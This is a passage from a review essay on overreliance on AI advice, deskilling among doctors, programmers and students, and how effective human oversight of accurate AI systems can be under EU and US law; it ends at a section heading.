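*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they could gain by checking, and accept the advice if the effort isn't worth it. On this view, most explanations fail to reduce overreliance because using them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. An explanation should reduce it when it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task.

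They tested this with mazes that had four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could catch the error. Other participants got the same route in words, such as "left, up, right, up", which is much harder to check. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 squares, which are easy to solve unaided, to 50 by 50.

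Across five studies with 731 people, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much a correct answer paid. Explanations could reduce overreliance, but only when they saved people enough effort. The theory also accounts for much of the disappointing evidence on explanations. Schemmer and colleagues list ten earlier results from five studies, of which three showed better reliance, three worse and four no effect. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people performed about as well with AI advice alone as with advice and an explanation.

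The mazes were a favourable test because the explanation always exposed the error. A language model can write a convincing case for a wrong diagnosis with no visible error in it. Heatmaps on medical images can also fail to expose errors. *AI Consilium* describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

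Explanations should work best where an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in a few seconds, and an accountant can check a figure against the invoice it came from. But checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, as Sánchez points out, so an explanation saves the doctor little work.

Explanations that only persuade could still be useful where people reject too much advice. In the hotel experiment, highlighting words raised the switching rate by 9 points, while the holding rate fell by only 2 points, which could be chance. People's accuracy fell by 1.6 points after they saw advice without highlights and rose by 2.5 points after they saw it with highlights. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supportive explanations only when a user's trust is low, to counter underreliance without encouraging people who already follow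 advice too readily.

### Showing when the system may be wrong

When AI advice is hard to check, a warning could help people decide which cases are worth checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with 72 doctors trained to use AI. The doctors had six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

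This is one of the few remedies with a measured benefit for doctors using a recent model. The gain is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, though the models and doctors were different. The trial of this remedy can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light also gave doctors the opinion of three more models, so some of the benefit may have come from extra information rather than better use of the original advice.

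The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to catch, because a person, not ChatGPT, had made them. If several models learned the same mistake from similar training data, the light could be green when the advice was wrong, and a doctor would have even less reason to check.

In the example with 200 cases, suppose the light is red for 14 of the 20 cases where only the doctor is right, and for 10 of the 40 where only the system is right. A doctor who keeps their own answer on red and takes the system's on green gets 130 + 30 + 14 = 174 right, more than the system's 170. If shared mistakes mean that the light is red for only 6 of the 20, the total falls to 166. The doctor does better than the system only if the warning saves more right answers than it leads the doctor to reject.

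A warning takes little of the doctor's time to read, but responding to it can take longer. Running three more models on every case also costs money. A hospital that tried this would need to track how often the light was red for good advice, because doctors who saw many false alarms might learn to ignore it.

### Training people to use advice

Training is probably the most common proposal, but there is little evidence for it. Qazi's team trained everyone in all three of its trials, so none compared trained doctors with untrained ones. The earliest trial showed that trained doctors did much better with GPT-4o, and the 2025 trial showed that trained doctors still did much worse when its advice was wrong. Both could be true if the course taught doctors to use AI more without teaching them to judge its advice better.

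A course might work better if it gave people feedback on their own mistakes as well as the system's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) presents people's illusion of their own competence as one obstacle to appropriate reliance, and lectures on how language models fail would not correct it. For example, practice on cases with known answers could show a doctor that they tend to reject good advice about rare diseases or accept bad advice that includes a citation.

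To test whether training works, a trial could randomly assign doctors to take a course or not, and also randomly assign them to receive either sound or partly flawed advice. The course would have succeeded if flawed advice reduced trained doctors' performance less than untrained doctors', and sound advice improved it at least as much. If flawed advice did less harm but sound advice also helped less, the trained doctors might simply have learned to distrust the system.

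## Loss of skill, and skill never gained

Judging a system's advice takes skill, and using that advice every day may weaken that skill. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, while never-skilling is the failure to gain one because the tool did the work during the person's training. Both can happen while results at work are improving, so an employer may not notice either.

### How a tool could weaken a skill

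Kahneman and Klein argued that skilled intuition requires long practice and quick, clear feedback. A tool can reduce both. Programmers who use software to write their code get less practice at writing it, and if they never run into an error, they never have to work out what caused it.

A tool can also change what people pay attention to. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors watched videos of bowel examinations. When a system marked possible growths on the screen, the doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance, perhaps because the doctors were waiting for the marks instead of searching. A habit like this could form and disappear quickly, whereas a skill lost through lack of practice would probably take longer to rebuild.

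Loss of skill, or failure to gain it, can be detected only by measuring how people perform without the tool. Suppose a radiologist classifies 80 percent of scans correctly alone and 90 percent with the tool. Two years later the radiologist still gets 90 percent with the tool but only 72 percent alone. If the hospital records only the work done with the tool, it will see no change.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured how fast people solved logic puzzles with and without AI. People who had used AI solved 0.22 fewer puzzles per minute when they later worked alone than they had with it. People who had never asked for AI solved 0.15 more per minute than before. In the final round, the AI users solved 3.42 puzzles per minute and the others solved 3.86. However, people chose whether to ask for help, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

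Deskilling and never-skilling require different comparisons. To detect deskilling, researchers test the same person before and after using the tool, preferably alongside similar people who did not use it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as easier to see, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. Someone who never gained a skill has no such record, so researchers have to compare trainees who learned with the tool to those who learned without it.

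### Poland: worse detection on days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, called an endoscopist, looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

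*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for marking possible growths. As part of a separate trial, the system was on some days and off on others. The paper compares colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

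The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Randomly assigning AI to particular days does not protect this comparison, because it does not control for differences between the first and second periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Zhou thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The doctors may also have been more rushed. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting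 the bowel, and inspection time could have affected detection considerably.

On days when they used the AI system, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they had it. In an earlier trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms, which would have brought their rate to about 34 percent. Different patients or a heavier workload could have lowered detection both on days with AI and on days without it. Skill loss could have done so too, if the system only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such systems may have looked good in earlier trials partly because using them made doctors worse on the cases without AI.

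The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five women among the endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 men, so the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the overall decline. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls. An unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to drop back without any outside cause (regression to the mean). Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at those centres.

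*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because endoscopists found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in each period, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of nearly half.

The speed of the decline is a better reason to doubt that the doctors had forgotten anything. By the end of the study, they had each done an average of about 40 to 60 examinations with AI. Someone with decades of experience is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like after so few examinations, but could well start searching less actively.

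### Norway: no clear change after the tool was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, adenoma or not, so counting polyps doesn't require laboratory analysis.

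| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Only the inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. Neither group's detection afterwards differed significantly from its starting level. Of the 13 endoscopists, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

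The odds ratio of 1.03, which allows for who did the examinations, shows that the inexperienced group kept almost none of its gain. The group's overall detection rate seems to show that it kept more than half, because three of the seven endoscopists, all of whom had started with below-average rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. If each endoscopist had done the same share of examinations as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30 percent, slightly below where it started.

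"No significant change" does not rule out a fairly large change. The confidence interval for the experienced group runs from about 23 percent, which would be a fall, to about 31 percent, which would be a rise. For the inexperienced group, it runs from about 27 to 39 percent. The Norwegian results therefore make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely among experienced doctors, but a loss of four or five percentage points remains possible.

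The results for the inexperienced group are also harder to interpret, because two problems could hide a loss of skill. First, the patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences tend to raise the detection rate, and the odds ratios in the table adjust for the endoscopist but not for the patients. Second, the last phase came an average of about 17 months after the first. Doctors early in their careers might improve in that time anyway, and there was no comparison group to measure by how much.

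### Can both results be right?

The difference between the two studies may be due to chance. A rough comparison of the odds ratios for experienced doctors gives a p-value of about 0.07.

If the gap is real, the different measures may explain part of it. The Norwegian study excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm. In a trial of a similar system described by Sánchez, the largest absolute gain came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. If doctors who get used to the marks mainly start missing tiny growths, the change could show up in the Polish measure but would mostly be absent from the Norwegian one. The loss would also be less serious, since tiny growths are less likely to become dangerous.

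Another difference, which Pedersen and colleagues emphasise, is that the Polish doctors were still using the system on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A doctor who expects to have the system's marks again soon may search less carefully without them. If this is the explanation, the effect would disappear once the tool was gone for good, so it would be closer to a lapse of attention than to a lost skill. It would still matter to patients, because a hospital that buys such a system will normally keep it, and its doctors will be in a similar position to the Polish ones when it fails.

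The experienced Norwegians may also have had little chance to become dependent on their system, because it did not improve their detection. Some found its sound signal disturbing, and if they largely ignored the system, it is unlikely to have changed how they worked.

A three-year Japanese study is closer to the Polish one because its endoscopists did examinations with and without AI throughout. The study team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports that the doctors maintained their detection without AI, and that those with high detection rates kept the improvement they had made. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over such a long period for other reasons.

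van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, question whether a fall in unaided detection is a loss at all. Doctors who leave the frame-by-frame watching to a system may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation". It is a reasonable possibility, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured whether the doctors improved at these other tasks.

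Together, the colonoscopy studies fit a temporary drop in attention at least as well as a loss of skill, and they don't rule out no effect at all. Sánchez likewise treats the Polish result only as a reason for further research. A better study would randomly assign endoscopists, instead of days or patients, to work with or without AI for a year, then test everyone without AI at the end of the year and again some months later. The group without AI would show any change unrelated to AI, and the second test would show whether a loss was temporary.

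### Software engineers learning something new

The evidence for never-skilling comes from randomised experiments, most of them very short. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which would write the correct code for both tasks if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

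The AI group scored 50 percent on average and the other group scored 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which ask people to find why code fails. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably helped.

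Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
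| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Engineers who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who had it find their errors did worst and were also the slowest. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the better programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts, so these results don't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking the right kind of question. The 86 percent figure also comes from only two people.

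The engineers also took the quiz within minutes of the task, so it cannot show whether the AI users would have caught up after a few weeks with Trio. On the other hand, current coding agents can complete much longer tasks with little input from the user. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using these agents, because working out what to ask the assistant may have taught the engineers something.

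### Mathematics with the answer one click away

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern among high-school students, as Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) recount in *Designing Against Deskilling*. Students who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better during practice than students without it, but worse in a later exam taken without AI. Those who had used GPT-4 did not notice that they had learned less. A second version of the tool gave guidance but held back full solutions. Maier and colleagues say this version prevented the loss, while Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, say it partly prevented it.

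Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 adults. In the second, people solved three easy fraction problems alone and then worked on 11 more, some people with GPT-5 and others without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three final problems. People who had used AI solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others.

The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. People who had access to AI but said they had not used it solved 89 percent. All these groups had done about equally well at the start, which makes it less likely that the first group was worse at fractions. They may still have been less interested in the task, since nobody's pay depended on correct answers.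 They also skipped more of the final problems than people without AI did.

These adults already knew something about fractions, and 15 minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that knowledge. More likely, they had missed the practice that the others got from solving 11 problems themselves, and some had lost the inclination to try. One such session hardly matters. It matters much more whether the effects add up over years of daily use, which these experiments were not designed to test.

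### Trainees who learned with a tool and kept the skill

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six endoscopists and found that those who had first trained with AI later did better on measures of quality when working without it. With so few people, a difference in talent could easily explain the result.

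In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while a system showed them the path an expert's instrument would take. They remained ahead of the comparison group in three tests without the guide. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined three studies of surgical training with 159 participants and found a small advantage for AI tutoring over expert teaching, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant if any one study was left out.

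In the stitching experiment, the guide showed trainees where to move but they still had to make every movement themselves, whereas the coding assistant could do the work the engineers were supposed to be learning. This difference probably matters more than whether the tool uses AI. A trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, which *Brainrot* (2026) describes, fits the same pattern. The consultants did better at unfamiliar data science tasks with generative AI, but Shen and Tamkin report that the improvement did not last once the consultants lost access to it.

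The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists are a partial exception. Their system marked the polyps directly, yet their later performance showed no clear loss or gain. They had already done at least 100 colonoscopies when the study began, so they were not learning from scratch. The system also marked only what the camera showed, so they still had to steer the tube and bring the whole bowel into view.

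### What older automation did

Older kinds of automation have been in use long enough to show their long-term effects. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. It looked at accountants who had worked for more than a decade with an automated system that followed fixed procedures and did not use AI. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Ten years without practice is a much more plausible cause of real forgetting than three months of using AI on some days. But the study covered only one group of accountants, so it cannot show how common such losses are.

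Pilots are a useful source of evidence because many airlines use similar automation and simulators can test everyone under the same conditions. In a reply to van de Sande and other critics, Budzyń and two colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

In a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, airline pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true in medicine, testing only whether doctors can still handle the instruments would miss the more serious loss, which is in their thinking.

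### Skills that may no longer matter

Losing a skill is not always bad. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger surgeons, trained to operate through small cuts or with robots, would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says they no longer need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of those complications.

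A tool that weakens unaided skill can still be good for patients overall. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 percent of patients before a system arrives. Afterwards they find them in 34 percent with the system and 22 percent without it. If the system is unavailable for a share $f$ of examinations, the average rate is

$$34(1-f) + 22f = 34 - 12f,$$

which is above 28 as long as $f$ is less than one half. A system that was down for one day in 20 would still raise the average to 33.4 percent. Occasional breakdowns are therefore a weak argument against using it. Hospitals could also postpone examinations that are not urgent until the system is working again.

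Errors are a more serious problem than breakdowns because nobody knows in advance which cases they will affect. Surgeons could do without the skill of opening the abdomen because something else took over its job. Doctors could do without the skill of spotting adenomas only if something else caught the ones the system misses. Until then, catching them depends on the doctor's own search, and a doctor who waits for the system's marks has stopped searching. The coding trial raises the same concern, since the AI group fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill most useful for finding mistakes in AI-written code.

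Some skills are therefore safer to lose than others. A programmer can forget the exact wording of a command, because the program will usually fail visibly if the AI gets it wrong. Forgetting how to tell whether a program does what the customer needs is much riskier, because the program may run without errors and still do the wrong thing. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals should preserve the abilities people need when automation is absent, working poorly or misleading.

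### Remedies and how little they have been tested

Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries and found wide support for measures to protect their skills. Of those surveyed, 84 percent supported training sessions without AI, 86 percent supported practice on simulators, and 70 percent supported a required minimum number of procedures without AI. Such rules would probably be acceptable, but the survey does not show whether they would work. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Lenharo that there is no established solution yet.

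The Polish study gives some reason to doubt the most obvious remedy, regular work without AI. Its endoscopists did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations without AI, far more than any proposed schedule of AI-free sessions would require. If the system caused their decline, frequent work without it did not prevent that. AI-free sessions might work better if doctors were told what they had missed, since switching the system off gives them practice but no feedback. AI-free work can also be hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's preliminary studies, 35 percent and about 25 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

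Another proposal is for doctors to attempt each case before consulting the system. Sánchez recommends that they form their own hypotheses first, but says this still needs testing. It makes sense as a way to preserve skill, because doctors keep practising and get quick feedback, which is valuable when the system is right. But the trials in which doctors answered first measured their accuracy on the same cases, not their unaided skill months later. Busy doctors may also soon start making only a token attempt.

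Holding back full solutions has better evidence behind it, from Bastani's trial, but it suits students more than professionals, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic system wants it to provide the diagnosis. Maier and colleagues also cite research in which such restrictions discouraged weaker learners, and other work showing that people may get around them.

Maier and colleagues tested a gentler approach with 704 people practising fractions. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. Between problems, some participants also saw messages about how much help they had asked for, what that meant for their learning, and whether they could solve the next problem themselves. These messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and improved results on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). For someone who would otherwise have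 solved 60 percent of the test problems, this means solving about 69 percent. Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer, and this scoring had no detectable effect.

This is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies, and the messages would be easy to add to existing tools. But the participants were practising for a test. A doctor or programmer with a deadline has a stronger reason to take the answer and may stop reading the messages after a week.

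Whatever remedy an employer chooses, it needs a way to tell whether skills are declining. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. This is difficult in colonoscopy, where a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists averaged fewer than 200 each per phase, so a hospital could rarely tell from ordinary records that a particular doctor was getting worse.

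In a more practical test, every doctor would review the same set of recorded examinations, with known findings, once a year without AI. Using the same recordings would remove the differences between patients that complicate both colonoscopy studies. The recordings would need to include growths the AI tends to miss, since those are the ones a doctor most needs to find alone. The test could not measure how well a doctor handles the colonoscope, and doctors may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. It would therefore be better at detecting forgotten knowledge than the everyday inattention that may explain the Polish result.

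## What oversight can do when the system is as good as the overseer

Human oversight means arrangements that let people notice, correct or stop a system's wrong outputs. It is easiest to justify when the person knows better than the system. Suppose a hospital's radiologists keep all their skills, but its system now reads lung scans as well as they do. A person who checks every case may then add nothing or even make the results worse. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States still count on people being able to check.

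### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They conclude that an effective overseer must meet four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it | The stop button does not work |
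| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it | The reviewer of Anna's tax advice does not notice the 2027 deadline |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it out | Watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that the overseer's mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | A racist overseer of university admissions marks down applicants of colour |

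Epistemic access suffers most as systems improve. An overseer who is clearly better than the system can treat any disagreement as a sign that the system is wrong, but this stops working as the system's accuracy approaches the overseer's. Suppose both are right on 90 percent of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the overseer is right only half the time.

| System's accuracy | How often the person is right when the two disagree |
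|---|---|
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% |
| 99% | 8% |

To overrule a system that is right 99 percent of the time, a person who disagrees with it needs to point to either a fact it did not have, such as the patient's hoarse voice, or a flaw in its reasoning.

The overseer's self-control suffers too. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is very reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they can slip into what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Even people who are trying hard tend to miss things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

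Overseers usually keep causal power formally, since a doctor can still reject the system's answer. But Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report after overruling a system may leave a wrong output alone if they think they could not explain their decision. The better the system's record, the harder it is to defend overruling it, even when the doctor is right.

Which intentions are fitting for an overseer depends more on the job than on the system. For example, a personnel manager may have to guard against unfair rejections and also invite only the strongest candidates, and these duties can conflict.

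### The reviewer as an error detector

Sterz and colleagues' four conditions leave open how good an overseer has to be. For a reviewer who checks individual cases, one reasonable minimum is that the final answers contain fewer errors than the system's original answers.

Suppose the system judges 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 percent of the wrong answers, which removes 20 errors. The reviewer also wrongly overrules 3 percent of the 950 right answers, which adds 28.5. About 58 errors remain, compared with 50 without review.

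Let $e$ be the system's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + f(1-e).$$

Setting this equal to $e$ gives the break-even rate of wrong overrides:

$$f = \frac{c\,e}{1-e}$$

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 2.1 percent. A reviewer who wrongly overrules more than that share of the system's correct judgements makes the results worse. The limit falls quickly as the system improves, even if the reviewer still corrects 40 percent of its errors.

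| System's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.04% |

If a system errs in 1 percent of cases, a reviewer who still wrongly overruled 3 percent of its right answers would raise the number of errors in 1,000 cases from 10 to about 36. If rare errors are also harder to spot, as Wolfe's experiment suggests, $c$ will fall, and so will the break-even rate.

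The skin doctors who used CORA rejected its correct advice too often to break even. They gave 736 answers, and CORA was wrong in roughly 95 of those cases. The doctors kept their own correct answer in 31 of them, so they corrected about a third of its errors. To break even, they could have rejected CORA's advice in only about 5 percent of the cases where it was right, but they rejected it in nearly 10 percent.

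An employer can apply this test without knowing $e$, $c$ or $f$. Each correction removes one error and each wrong override adds one, so review reduces errors only if corrections outnumber wrong overrides. A hospital could therefore follow up only the cases where a doctor overruled the system, and count how often the doctor was right and how often the system was.

### Errors that an average hides

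This count treats all errors as equal, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary repeat scan. Suppose each system error that the reviewer could correct does $K$ times as much harm as a wrong override. Review then reduces harm if

$$K\,c\,e > f(1-e).$$

When the system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the reviewer in the example corrects 4 errors and adds about 30. Review is still worthwhile if $K$ is above about 7.4, and many people would accept eight unnecessary scans to find one more cancer.

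However, wrong overrides can be just as serious, since a radiologist can dismiss a cancer that the system has flagged. A hospital could prevent this by letting reviewers add follow-up tests but not cancel the ones the system recommends. Reviewers could then do harm only by ordering unnecessary tests.

Different radiologists make different mistakes, whereas a system can repeat the same one everywhere it runs. Suppose it misreads scans of patients with a particular implant, who account for one scan in 2,000. A radiologist who checks 5,000 scans a year would see two or three of these, probably too few to reveal a pattern. If hospitals used the system on four million scans a year, the same error would affect 2,000 of them.

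Other errors, such as the racial bias in the system that measured illness by the cost of care, are invisible in any single case. A nurse looking at one patient's score would have had nothing to compare it with. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores of thousands of patients with their actual health.

People may also want a right to contest a decision, however accurate the system is on average. A person refused a loan may have information that the lender's system lacks, for example that a debt on their file belongs to someone with the same name.

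Appeals also give reviewers a higher share of wrong decisions. Suppose half of the 50 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 5 percent of the other 950. There are then about 72 appeals, of which about a third are justified. A reviewer who corrects 40 percent of the errors can wrongly overrule up to 21 percent of the right decisions before doing more harm than good, compared with 2.1 percent when reviewing every decision. But appeals work only for people who suspect a mistake, and a patient whose cancer the system missed has no reason to complain until symptoms appear.

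### What the law asks

Most medical AI counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

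Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of their "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article names only this bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and so does too little about how design and context cause the bias. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI.

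Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The article will cover systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older lung-scan system indefinitely without Article 14 applying to it.

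One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The draft that covers human oversight, which the Spanish AI agency AESIA mentions in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), is still in development. For now, providers have no official standard for deciding whether oversight is effective, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

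Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right to avoid decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that other laws authorise. Under the first two, people can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

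An organisation might try to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 rule out token approval and require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Token approval is hard to detect when the system performs at expert level. A competent reviewer might agree with such a system 99 percent of the time for good reasons, and an outsider would struggle to tell this reviewer from someone who approves everything.

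The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets that law, gives four criteria that the software must meet:

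1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

A lung-scan system counts as a device because it analyses images, and this is true no matter how well it explains its results. A program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history, as MYCIN did, can avoid device regulation if it meets the other criteria. A program that predicts the risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours counts as a device.

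Time pressure is now part of the fourth criterion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, explains that the FDA thinks doctors may be unable to review the basis for advice meant for time-critical decisions. The agency has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

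These are sensible things to check, but the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do. Doctors can miss the error even with the basis in front of them, as the skin doctors often did with CORA's citations.

### Green's case against oversight rules

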